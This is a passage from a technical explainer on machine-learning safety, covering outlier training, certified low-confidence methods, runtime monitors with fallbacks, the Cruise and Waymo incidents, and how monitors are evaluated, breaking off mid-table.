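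These experiments all concern ambiguity. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained SelectiveNet without outliers and tested it on held-out data from the same sources, so the selection head never learned what to do with an input such as a Chinese sign. Developers can set the rejection threshold for a target coverage using a sample of unlabelled inputs. With 5,000 inputs, the true coverage will be within about 2 percentage points of the target with 95 per cent confidence, but only while the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the sample.

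### Training on outliers

For novelty rejection, developers can show the model outliers during training and reward it for being uncertain about them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) call this Outlier Exposure in their paper *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. They took a trained classifier with K classes and continued to train it on a mixture of ordinary examples (x, y) and outliers x′, minimising the average of

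−log f_y(x) + λ · (−(1/K) Σ_k log f_k(x′)).

The first part is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when the model gives each of the K classes the same probability, 1/K. With ten classes that is 10 per cent, far below any sensible threshold. For images, a λ of 0.5 was chosen to keep the effect on ordinary accuracy negligible.

They then tested the classifiers on kinds of outlier that were in neither set. Before Outlier Exposure, the CIFAR-10 classifier had to reject 34.9 per cent of ordinary pictures to catch 95 per cent of the outliers. Afterwards it had to reject only 9.5 per cent. For a classifier with 200 classes of photograph, the figure fell from 66.3 to 14.0 per cent. The method also worked on text. To catch 90 per cent of outliers, a classifier of newsgroup messages had to reject 42.4 per cent of ordinary messages before Outlier Exposure and 4.9 per cent afterwards.

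Developers could use the same outliers to train an explicit "reject" class, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that this detected outliers less well than spreading the probability over the existing classes. Spreading the probability can also teach a model to reject ambiguous inputs if developers train it on different examples. *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (2023) trains a classifier, collects the validation examples it misclassified, and then trains the classifier to have low confidence on them.

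### Outliers that the training did not include

There is some good evidence that training a model on one kind of outlier helps it reject other kinds too. This matters because developers cannot collect examples of everything the model might meet, and the outliers they leave out may be the dangerous ones. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a classifier of house numbers using photographs of natural scenes as example outliers, then tested it on icons such as emojis, which look nothing like natural scenes. To catch 95 per cent of the icons, the classifier had to reject 0.3 per cent of house numbers, down from 11.4 per cent without the example outliers.

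But the training outliers have to be varied and realistic. When Hendrycks and colleagues used ordinary images distorted with noise, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other outliers. Using only CIFAR-10 images as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped either. Quantity matters less, since 50,000 images from a collection of 80 million worked almost as well as the whole collection.

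Performance seems to depend most on how close the new outliers are to the model's own task. The table shows results from two papers. Hein and colleagues used smoothed random noise as training outliers, while Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, used OpenImages, a large collection of photographs. Each figure is the chance that a random ordinary picture receives higher confidence than a random outlier, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

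| Classifier | Training outliers | Test outliers | Ordinary training (%) | With training outliers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed noise | House numbers | 85.0 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Smoothed noise | CIFAR-100 | 85.6 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | House numbers | 81.9 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | Classrooms | 76.4 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | CIFAR-10 | 77.7 | 77.4 |

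Exposure to outliers during training greatly helped the model recognize house numbers and classrooms as outliers, but it did not help with everyday objects photographed in the same style as the model's own classes. Meinke and colleagues report that methods separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 better when the training outliers came from the 80 million images Hendrycks and colleagues had used. That collection is unusually close to the task because it includes the CIFAR pictures, which Hendrycks and colleagues had to remove before training.

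The objection therefore mostly holds for near outliers, but mostly fails for distant ones. A Chinese sign is a near outlier for a European sign detector, and training on photographs of classrooms would probably do little to prepare the detector for it. Signs from other countries would be better training outliers, and developers can foresee needing them. These results date from 2018 to 2021 and come from fairly small networks, so the figures may differ for current models.

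### Distance-aware networks

In a distance-aware network, confidence depends on how far the input is from the training data, so the network does not need an example of each kind of outlier. The radial basis function network, an old design, has this property because it compares the input with stored examples, each of which adds to the logits by an amount that shrinks rapidly with distance. Far from all the stored examples, the logits are close to zero, and the softmax function gives each of the K classes a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues proved this and gave a formula for the distance required, but they left getting the same result for modern networks as an open problem.

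*Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) offers a partial solution called CCU, which adds two density estimators to a classifier. One estimates how common inputs like the current one are among ordinary data, and the other estimates how common they are among outliers. Because the classifier's probabilities depend on both estimates, its confidence provably falls far from the training data. According to Meinke and colleagues, however, the estimators are too crude to give a guarantee for images close to the training data, and in earlier tests CCU improved on Outlier Exposure only for very distant inputs such as random noise. Pixel distance is also a poor guide to meaning. For example, an image of a European sign in daylight may be closer to an image of a Chinese sign in daylight than to an image of the same European sign at night.

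### Certified low confidence

An attacker can defeat Outlier Exposure by altering the outlier slightly. When Meinke and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.01 in each colour value, about 2.5 levels out of 255, attacked outliers almost always received higher confidence than ordinary pictures. Hein and colleagues had earlier developed ACET, which uses adversarial training. During training, they searched around each noise image for the version that received the highest confidence, then trained the model to be less confident on it. This worked against the attacks they tried, and the error rate on ordinary pictures hardly changed. Like adversarial training for accuracy, ACET gives no guarantee against a stronger search. Meinke and colleagues later attacked ACET and a newer method of the same type, ATOM, and found both much less robust than ATOM's developers had claimed.

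Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, obtained a guarantee with interval bound propagation, which tracks a range of possible values through the network instead of a single input. For example, if two values each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a unit that computes twice the first minus the second must give a result between 0.2 and 0.8. Repeating this layer by layer gives an upper limit on the network's confidence for every permitted alteration of the input, and training lowers that limit around the outliers. The limits become loose in deep networks, so the method needs shallow ones. The 2020 paper claims that little accuracy is lost, but the same researchers later reported that the method had 91 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95 per cent for an ordinary network.

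Their newer method, ProoD, avoids most of this loss by leaving the classifier as deep as developers like and certifying only a small second network. This second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability q that an input belongs to the task. If s_k is the classifier's probability for class k, the combined probability is

q·s_k + (1 − q)/K.

Since s_k cannot exceed 1, the confidence cannot exceed q + (1 − q)/K, whatever an attacker does to the classifier. With ten classes and a certified limit of 0.3 on q, the maximum confidence is 37 per cent. ProoD also avoids the problem described in the ReLU theorem, high confidence far from the training data. The weights in the discriminator's last layer are all negative, so as an input moves away from the training data, q falls towards zero and the confidence towards 1/K. The proof needs a further technical condition, which held in every case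 Meinke and colleagues checked.

ProoD correctly classified 97.25 per cent of photographs of nine types of animal, about the same as Outlier Exposure. It was also about as good at detecting unaltered outliers, which were pictures of flowers, aircraft and cars. When an attacker could alter every outlier, the chance that an animal picture received higher confidence than an outlier was guaranteed to be at least 57.5 per cent for flowers, 67.4 for aircraft and 65.7 for cars. Outlier Exposure scored below 2 per cent on this measure under actual attack. ProoD is a clear improvement, but its guarantee is still closer to the 50 per cent expected from guessing than to reliable rejection. On CIFAR-100, the guaranteed figures were below 25 per cent.

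Researchers disagree about whether certification is worth this trade-off. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) argues that certified methods cannot compete with adversarially trained ones at the common budget of 8/255, about three times the budget in the main ProoD tests. At the smaller budget on CIFAR-10, ProoD's guaranteed scores for three of the four kinds of outlier were higher than the scores of two adversarially trained detectors under actual attack. ProoD protects only against altered outliers, so it does not stop an attacker from making the model misread an ordinary sign. It also needs suitable outliers for training.

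### Rejecting for both reasons

A deployed model receives both ambiguous and novel inputs, and Chow's rule can account for both if the probability it uses reflects both. Suppose an input belongs to the task with probability q and, if it does, the model's answer is right with probability p. If outliers have no right answer, the overall probability that the model is right is q × p. With the costs used earlier, the model should answer only when q × p exceeds 95 per cent. Even if p is 99 per cent, q must be at least about 96 per cent.

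*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that the best strategy must trade off detecting the model's misclassifications against separating outliers from ordinary inputs. A method that does only one of these well can therefore be a poor choice overall. SelectiveNet estimates a quantity related to p, while Outlier Exposure and ProoD mainly improve the estimate of q.

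The right value of q also depends on how often outliers occur in use, which the training data do not show. ProoD's discriminator starts from the assumption that half of all inputs are outliers. For CIFAR-10, Meinke and colleagues shifted this assumption to the equivalent of about one in 21, but they chose the shift by its performance on training outliers because they had no real frequencies. Developers of a traffic-sign detector would have to estimate how often foreign signs appear on the roads where it will be used.

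## How does a separate monitor work, and what follows an alarm?

Developers can add a separate monitor that decides whether the rest of the system may use each output, instead of teaching the model itself to reject inputs. Some monitors check the operating conditions, some compare the input with the training data, and some look for signs of error inside the model or in its answer. An alarm only blocks an output, so the system also needs a fallback, such as a simpler controller, a human or a safe stop. Engineers can plan so that the system can always switch to a safe fallback. Without such planning, the fallback can cause new problems, as it did with driverless taxis in 2023 and 2025.

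### Parallel and serial layouts

In the parallel layout, the model and the monitor receive the same input at the same time. Suppose a car's camera photographs a speed-limit sign in fog. The model labels the sign, while the monitor uses the same image to score how unreliable that label is likely to be. Both results go to a gate, a simple program that compares the score with a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the gate passes the label to the car's speed controller. If the score is above it, the gate blocks the label and starts the fallback.

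The monitor is often a neural network too. In *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) describe the usual way to build one. Developers run the main network on labelled examples, record where it succeeds and fails, and train a second network to predict the failures. During use, the second network runs alongside the main one and needs no labels.

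In the serial layout, the monitor comes before the model, and the model never processes an input that the monitor rejects. Dario and colleagues built a system of this type for their runway detector and added another monitor after the model. A landing image must pass a check of the aircraft's position and then a check of the image's appearance before the detector searches it for a runway. An image taken 4 nautical miles out fails the first check, because the limit is 3, and a badly fogged image taken from the right position fails the second. After the detector runs, the last monitor examines its internal values before the result goes any further.

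The parallel layout is faster. If the model takes 30 milliseconds and the monitor 20, the gate can act after about 30 milliseconds in parallel but only after 50 in series. The serial layout avoids running the model on rejected inputs, which saves computation. Developers cannot always choose freely between the two, because a monitor that reads the model's internal values cannot finish until the model has produced them.

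### Where monitors come from

Safety monitors are older than machine learning. In dependability engineering, which is about building systems that stay safe when something goes wrong, a monitor checks quantities such as speed or pressure against rules that experts wrote after analysing the hazards. Dario and colleagues note that this works well when engineers can measure the system's state and express the hazard as a formula. In image recognition, engineers can usually do neither. A car has no second instrument that shows what a sign means, and a safety engineer would learn nothing from a rule about the value of one artificial neuron.

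Limited performance or an incomplete specification can create a hazard even when every part works as built, as Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. A monitor that checks only for failed sensors and crashed programs would therefore miss a sign that the model misread.

Engineers responded with monitors that learn from data what normal inputs look like. Christopher Bishop proposed an early one, called novelty detection, in 1994. He estimated how densely the training data covered each region of the input space and treated a network's output as unreliable where the density was low.

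The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, provides a fallback after an alarm. It pairs a high-performance controller that engineers can't fully verify with a simpler, verifiable one. A decision module switches to the simpler controller early enough for it to bring the system to safety. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) describes an adaptation in which the high-performance controller is a neural network.

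### ODD monitors

An ODD monitor checks whether the system is operating under the conditions its engineers designed it for. It usually needs sensors other than the camera. For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues assume that a satellite receiver supplies the aircraft's position and that inertial sensors supply its attitude. The monitor checks six values against fixed limits. Besides meeting the limits on distance and descent angle, the aircraft must be within 4 degrees of the runway's line to either side, with roll and yaw of at most 10 degrees either way and pitch between −8 and 0 degrees. These rules are explicit, so engineers can verify and certify the monitor much as they would conventional software.

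However, an ODD monitor can enforce only the conditions it has data for. The runway ODD also requires clear daylight, but the image collection contained no weather data, so the monitor checked only position and attitude. When Dario and colleagues added artificial fog to the test images, the position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the fog. Similarly, a car that checks its location could be set not to use a European sign detector in China, but it would still run it on a Chinese sign in a European street.

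Some robots apply a similar check to places instead of conditions. Rahman and colleagues describe a robot that uses its record of earlier visits to a location to estimate how well its pedestrian detector will work there, and allows or refuses autonomous operation based on that estimate. The robot must have visited the location before, so the method suits a delivery robot on a fixed route better than a car that may go anywhere.

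### OOD monitors

An OOD monitor compares the input with the training data and ignores what the model makes of it. The simplest version sets limits on a few measurable properties of the image. Dario and colleagues used four: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They built the monitor in three steps:

1. They computed the four properties for every training image.
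2. They fitted a curve called a beta distribution to the values of each property, and set limits that cut off the most extreme values, for example the rarest 1 per cent.
3. For each new image, the monitor computes the same four properties and raises an alarm if any one of them is outside its limits.

Heavy fog washes out edges and colours, so it can push an image past these limits. The method also produces some false alarms by design. If the limits for each property exclude 1 per cent of the training images, the four together exclude up to 4 per cent, although the model may handle those images well.

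These limits detect semantic shift poorly. A Chinese sign photographed on a clear day has ordinary brightness and edges, so the monitor accepts it. Because the monitor checks each property separately, it also accepts an image whose brightness and saturation are each common but never occurred together in training. To detect new content, the monitor needs a richer description of the image, which it usually has to learn.

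An autoencoder is a common way to learn such a description. It is a network that compresses an image x into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds an image x̂ from that list. Developers train it on the same images as the model, adjusting it to make x̂ as close to x as possible. The list is too short to encode every possible image, so the autoencoder becomes good at rebuilding the patterns that recur in the training data and tends to do worse on others. The monitor uses the reconstruction error,

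a(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²,

and raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. If the training images all show runways in clear weather, for example, falling snow will probably raise the error.

The reconstruction error measures how unusual the whole image is, which may have little to do with whether the model is wrong. Strange clutter in the background can raise the error even when the sign is legible. An unfamiliar sign that covers 1 per cent of the image may barely change the error.

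### Out-of-model-scope monitors

An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor checks the values in a model's inner layers or its output for signs that the model is making an error. Researchers have published most of these methods as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, but Dario and colleagues argue that this name is wrong. The model's internal values depend both on the input and on how the model has processed it. An alarm may therefore mean that the input is unfamiliar or that the model has processed a familiar one incorrectly, and the alarm doesn't show which. Dario and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge these monitors by whether they catch the model's errors. The cause of an alarm matters mainly to the developers who later have to find out what went wrong.

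**Softmax and energy scores.** The simplest OMS monitor applies Chow's rule from outside the model, rejecting an output when the softmax confidence is below a threshold, and overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs defeats it just as easily. Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed a different score in 2020, the energy. For logits z_k it is

E(x) = −log Σ_k e^(z_k),

and the monitor raises an alarm when the energy is too high. Unlike softmax confidence, energy depends on the size of the logits as well as the gaps between them. Take a model with two classes. Logits of 8 and 5 give a confidence of 95 per cent, and so do logits of 3 and 0, because the gap is 3 in both cases. The energies are about −8.05 and −3.05, so a threshold of −5 accepts the first output and rejects the second. That helps if unfamiliar inputs produce small logits, as they often do. But energy does not cure the overconfidence of ReLU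 networks far from the training data. If the largest logit rises with distance, the energy falls, and a very strange input gets a better score than an ordinary one.

**Mahalanobis distance.** Kimin Lee and colleagues applied this older statistical measure to neural networks in 2018. Let h(x) be the list of values that an input x produces in one of the model's inner layers. From the training data, developers compute the average list μ_c for each class c. They also compute a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each value varies around its class average and which values tend to rise and fall together. The squared distance of a new input from the nearest class is

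D(x)² = min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c).

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ scales each deviation relative to the normal variation. Suppose two values vary independently, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. An input that differs from the class average by 0.5 in the first value is at a distance of 0.5, which is unremarkable. The same difference in the second value gives a distance of 5, which would normally cause an alarm. The method assumes that each class forms a single cloud around its average and that all the clouds have the same shape. If a class consists of two separate groups, its average may lie in the empty space between them, and the monitor will then score inputs in that space as the most normal.

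**Box abstraction.** A box-abstraction monitor records the range of each internal value instead of its average. Suppose an inner layer has two features. Over the training images the model got right, the first feature ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 and the second from 1.1 to 2.4. These ranges define a box. If a new input produces the values (0.5, 3.0), the first is within its range but the second is above 2.4, so the point is outside the box and the monitor raises an alarm. If the values were (0.5, 2.0), the monitor would accept the model's output.

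A single box can contain large areas with no training points. Suppose the training points form two groups. In one, the first value runs from 0.2 to 0.4 and the second from 1.1 to 1.5. In the other, the first runs from 0.7 to 0.9 and the second from 2.0 to 2.4. A single box around both groups accepts (0.8, 1.2), although no training point is near it. Developers therefore divide the points into groups and draw a smaller box around each. The monitor accepts an input that falls inside any of these boxes, so it would reject (0.8, 1.2). The check is fast because it only compares the input's values with stored limits.

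Dario and colleagues used boxes to monitor their runway detector. For each runway it reported, they took the values from its last layer. They kept only the values from correct detections, so that the boxes would describe where the model works rather than everything it saw in training.

A monitor that checks only reported objects can't catch one the model missed entirely. Rahman and colleagues describe methods for this case. One examines the inner layers of an object detector for places where it may have missed something. Others check whether detections are consistent. If a detector finds a pedestrian in only one image of a stereo pair, or in one video frame but not the next, it has probably made a mistake in one of them. A related approach runs several models, or several random variations of one model, on the same input and treats disagreement as a warning. These comparisons don't work when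 the mistakes agree, for example when both cameras face the same low sun.

The ODD, OOD and OMS monitors catch partly different errors. In the runway tests, all three together caught more than twice as many of the model's errors as any one alone, though they also blocked more correct outputs.

### Fallbacks

Rahman and colleagues list three responses to a monitor's alarm: hand control to a less capable but safe system, hand it to a human operator, or enter a fail-safe mode. Each response depends on something that may be missing when the alarm comes.

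A simpler controller can serve as a fallback only if it can do enough of the job. Delseny and colleagues observe that engineers generally use machine learning for functions that no other technique performs as well. The fallback for a sign reader might therefore be a rule that keeps the car in its lane at low speed, which requires less information, and is unlikely to be a conventional program that reads signs. Systems with more hardware can use redundancy. If two components disagree, at least one is wrong and the system can switch to a safe state. With three components, two can outvote the one that is wrong and the system can keep going.

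Handing over to a human works only if the human is available, attentive and quick enough, and stopping works only if it is possible and safe. An aircraft can brake on the ground but not in the air, and a car that stops in a tunnel creates a new hazard. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) criticise earlier work for assuming that some fallback, such as a handover to a human, is always safe. Their example is a delivery drone whose fallback is to land. If the alarm comes while the drone is above a busy road, landing at once may be more dangerous than flying on.

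Shields avoid a complete handover by correcting one action at a time. Könighofer and colleagues distinguish two designs for systems that choose their own actions. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the system chooses, and a post-shield replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. Engineers can compute a shield automatically from a formal safety requirement, such as "two robots should never collide", and a mathematical model of the environment. The guarantee is strong but depends on knowing the true state of the environment. If the perception system misses the other robot, a shield that relies on the same perception may allow a collision.

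Some shields also need time to compute. Könighofer and colleagues describe one method that works out during operation which of the next few actions are safe, with no guaranteed limit on how long this takes. They say it suits settings where the system can pause without harm until the result is ready. Any fallback that involves waiting also assumes that a pause is harmless.

### Keeping a recovery plan feasible

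Sinha and colleagues designed a controller that limits its reliance on perception so that it can always recover if perception fails at the next moment. It builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again with new measurements.

Their method starts from a recovery set, a set of states in which the vehicle can stay safe without the perception system. A drone that has landed in a field with its motors off is in such a state, because it no longer needs to see obstacles. Formally, let x be the vehicle's state, w a disturbance such as wind, and g(x) the measurements that stay reliable when perception fails, such as speed. A set X_R is a recovery set under a policy π_R if

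f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) ∈ X_R for every x in X_R and every possible w,

where f gives the state at the next time step. In other words, once the vehicle is in the set, the policy keeps it there whatever the wind does.

At every time step, the controller computes a normal plan and a fallback plan together. The fallback plan may use only the reliable measurements. It must start with the same action as the normal plan, end in the recovery set, and keep the vehicle safe at every step despite any possible disturbance and any perception errors up to a stated tolerance. The vehicle carries out the shared first action and checks the monitor. If there is no alarm, the controller computes two new plans. If there is an alarm, the vehicle continues with the fallback plan, whose first step it has already taken.

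The guarantee fails if perception goes wrong without an alarm, so Sinha and colleagues also calibrate the monitor. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets thresholds from past examples without assuming a particular distribution. Developers run trials in which they know the vehicle's true state. In each trial, they note the monitor's score at the first moment when the perception error exceeds the tolerance. Let A be the collection of these scores and n the number of them that are higher than the current score. Leaving aside ties, the monitor raises an alarm when

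(n + 1)/(|A| + 1) ≤ 1 − δ,

where δ is a chosen risk. Suppose developers have recorded 99 faults and set δ at 5 per cent. The monitor then raises an alarm unless at least 95 of the 99 recorded faults had higher scores than the current one. If a fault occurs, the chance that no alarm has come by then is at most δ + 1/(|A| + 1), or 6 per cent.

This limit holds even if the underlying score is crude, but a poor score meets it only by raising many unnecessary alarms. Developers also need more than 19 recorded faults to keep the total risk at 5 per cent, because with fewer the monitor would have to sound all the time.

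The method's main weakness is that the faults in use must resemble those in the trials. Sinha and colleagues include a term in the formula for any difference, but nobody can estimate it closely in advance. The method suits developers who know they are moving a system to new conditions, such as an aircraft trained on American runways that will operate in Europe, and can run trials there first. It offers much less protection against an outlier that nobody expected.

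### Simulated drones and aircraft

Sinha and colleagues first tried the planning method on a simulated drone with a perfect monitor, so these trials tested only the fallback. In one, the drone was landing by camera when its position estimate became random. The drone crashed under an ordinary controller, which assumes that perception will stay reliable. The fallback-safe controller abandoned the landing and flew the drone up into open space.

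In another trial, the drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. The fallback-safe controller slowed down, kept a landing spot on the near side within reach, and crossed once it had found a plan that would reach a landing spot on the far side. A comparison controller flew normally and looked for a fallback only after perception failed, when it could land only on the road. The fallback-safe method makes the drone fly more slowly on every trip, whether or not perception fails.

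The whole system, including the monitor, was tested in a realistic flight simulator. An aircraft taxied along a runway while a neural network estimated its position from camera images, and the aircraft had to stay within 6 metres of the centre line. The network had learned from 40,000 images, all taken on clear mornings, and the trials added rain, snow and darkness. The monitor's score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the same clear mornings. The fallback was to brake to a stop. An estimate counted as faulty if it was wrong by more than 1.3 metres in position or 7 degrees in heading.

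The system was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900 new ones. The share of missed faults stayed within the calculated limit at every risk level, and there were almost no false alarms at risk levels down to 5 per cent. With the risk set at 10 per cent, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80 per cent of the runs that ended in an emergency stop would otherwise have ended off the runway, and the other stops were unnecessary. The aircraft could not resume normal operation after a stop.

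This is good evidence that a simple monitor, calibrated on a modest amount of data, can protect a system in conditions its developers anticipated. But the test weather came from the same distribution as the calibration weather, and braking on an empty runway is one of the easiest fallbacks possible.

### A monitor for robot arms

Newer robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce the robot's movements. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts, during a task, whether the robot will fail at it. At each moment, the monitor reads the values the model computes just before producing a movement, and a small network turns the sequence of values so far into a failure score between 0 and 1.

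The difficulty is in the training labels. Recording that a robot failed to put a carrot in a bowl is easy, but having someone mark the moment when the attempt went wrong takes much more work. If the robot grasped the carrot well and failed only when placing it, labelling every moment of the run as a failure would teach the monitor to treat a good grasp as a sign of failure. Park and colleagues instead train the monitor so that the highest score in a failed run is above the highest score in a successful one. They also find the point in each failed run where the score rises most sharply, and train the monitor to give higher scores after it than before it. The monitor thus learns roughly when failures begin without anyone marking the moment.

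Park and colleagues also set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, but they calibrate it on successful runs. Their method therefore limits false alarms, whereas Sinha and colleagues' method limits missed faults. Limiting missed faults is more useful for safety, but it requires recorded failures. These are harder to collect than successful runs, because failures on real machinery may break equipment.

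In tests on two simulated benchmarks and a real robot arm, the monitor raised alarms close to when human annotators judged that the failure had begun. It was also 13.1 per cent more accurate than a monitor based on a general vision-language model, and more than 2,000 times as fast. Speed matters because an alarm is useful only if it leaves time to stop the arm before it drops something. General measures of unfamiliarity worked poorly on new tasks. With one robot model, Mahalanobis distance, one such measure, had a balanced accuracy of 67 per cent on tasks seen in training and 51 per cent on new ones, where guessing would give 50. This is probably because even successful attempts at a new task look unfamiliar.

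### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi hit the pedestrian too and stopped. It then pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023). The pedestrian was critically injured.

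Pulling over was the fallback. The *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on the defect, published by NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, explains that after a collision a Cruise car would either pull over or stay where it was, depending on the other road users involved, the location of the impact and how severe the collision seemed. The collision-detection software could make the car pull over when it should have stayed still, particularly after the car hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. The report states that this problem contributed to the car's response on 2 October, and acknowledges that pulling over in such a case could increase the risk of injury.

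A collision triggered this fallback, not an alarm about an unfamiliar image, so the case provides little evidence about how well monitors detect outliers. It does show how the choice of response can go wrong. Getting out of traffic is sensible after many minor collisions, but here the safe response was to stay still. The car chose between the two using its own assessment of the accident, which was unreliable in this case. Sinha and colleagues avoid this dependence by letting the fallback use only measurements that stay accurate when perception fails.

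The recall covered 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA. Cruise estimated that without new software, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, even a large programme of road tests might never reveal the problem. Developers would have to look for it by simulating accidents in which the fallback makes things worse.

### Waymo's stalled cars in December 2025

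On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out of action across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis had a rule to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car would occasionally ask for confirmation and wait for the answer before proceeding. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) quotes Waymo as saying that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but that many requests came at once and created a backlog. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) says the taxis froze and caused traffic jams. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city-wide gridlock primarily to the scale of the power cut and the number of dead traffic lights. Both accounts can be true, because cars that stop to wait make an existing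 jam worse.

Each request was reasonable, but the fallback failed because all the cars shared it and needed it at the same time. Suppose a remote team can answer 60 requests a minute and 90 arrive each minute. The queue grows by 30 a minute, so after 20 minutes it holds 600 requests and a new one waits 10 minutes. On an ordinary day, cars meet unusual situations at different times, so the company can roughly estimate how many staff it needs from the average number of requests. The average is no help when a power cut puts the same unusual input in front of hundreds of cars at once.

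Some of the stalled taxis were also blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first, according to the Stanford commentary. That may be difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually used a second fallback for the whole fleet, telling the cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to its depots in waves.

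Waymo then announced a software update that gives its cars more information about regional power cuts. This should reduce the number of requests, since a car with that information has less reason to send one at a dark traffic light. Part of Waymo's response to the overloaded fallback was therefore to make the cars better at handling the unusual input themselves.

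## How many failures do monitors catch, and at what cost?

Monitors catch some of a model's errors, but they usually reject many correct outputs too. In a 2026 study of runway detection, three monitors together caught about half of the detector's errors. They also rejected its correct output on 31 per cent of all images. Published scores for outlier detection often look much better, but they usually measure how well an outlier detector recognises unusual inputs, not how well it catches errors. The tests also contain far more outliers than most systems would meet in use.

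### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures of what a monitor achieves and costs. In their simplest form, take n test inputs. Write f(xᵢ) for the model's answer to input xᵢ, yᵢ for the right answer, and m(xᵢ) for the monitor's decision, which is 1 if it rejects the output and 0 if it accepts it. Then

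safety gain = (number of inputs with f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 1) / n,

residual hazard = (number of inputs with f(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 0) / n,

availability cost = (number of inputs with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and m(xᵢ) = 1) / n.

Suppose a model misreads 100 of 1,000 signs, and the monitor rejects 60 of the misread signs and 90 of the correctly read signs. The safety gain is 6 per cent, the residual hazard 4 per cent and the availability cost 9 per cent. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate, here 10 per cent, because the monitor either rejects an error or lets it through.

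A low residual hazard means little unless the availability cost is also known. Bensalem and colleagues describe the extreme case, a monitor that raises a warning on every input, which makes the system safe but its performance bad. Even a monitor that rejected 40 per cent of outputs at random would catch about 40 per cent of the errors, so a good monitor has to catch clearly more errors than random rejection at the same rate.

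### The runway-detection study

Dario and colleagues tested their three monitors on 2,212 synthetic landing images of 79 runways, none of which had appeared in training. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported one that was not there, or drew a box whose overlap with the true one was less than 70 per cent of the area the two covered together. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images.

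The first three columns of figures in the table are shares of all images. The last column, which can be calculated from them, is the share of rejected images on which the detector was wrong.

| Monitors | Safety gain (%) | Residual hazard (%) | Availability cost (%) | Errors among rejected images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| ODD (position and attitude) | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22 |
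| OOD (image properties) | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21 |
| OMS (model's internal values) | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38 |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 21 |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27 |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 26 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24 |

Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard from 20.2 to 10.5 per cent by rejecting 40.8 per cent of the images. Rejecting the same share at random would have cut it to about 12 per cent. The detector was still wrong on 17.7 per cent of the images that the monitors accepted. Most of the improvement therefore came from using the detector less often, and only a little from picking out its errors.

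Only the OMS monitor did clearly better than chance by itself. It rejected fewer than two correct outputs for each error it caught, while the other two monitors rejected between three and four.

This comparison somewhat understates the ODD monitor's performance. If the aircraft is too far from the runway, the monitor should reject the image even if the detector is right, yet the rejection still counts as lost availability. On the images that passed the ODD check, the OOD and OMS monitors together caught about a third of the remaining errors and wrongly rejected 19 per cent of the images. That is still a poor result, and Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitored system's availability is too low for safety-critical use. They chose simple monitors to illustrate their framework, so more sophisticated ones may well do better.

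### Fog, blur and noise

Dario and colleagues then corrupted the same images in five ways, each at three strengths. The table shows results for four of the fifteen tests, again as shares of all images. It leaves out the ODD monitor, which does not use the images.

| Corruption | Detector errors (%) | OOD: safety gain (%) | OOD: availability cost (%) | OMS: safety gain (%) | OMS: availability cost (%) |
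|---|---|---|---|---|---|
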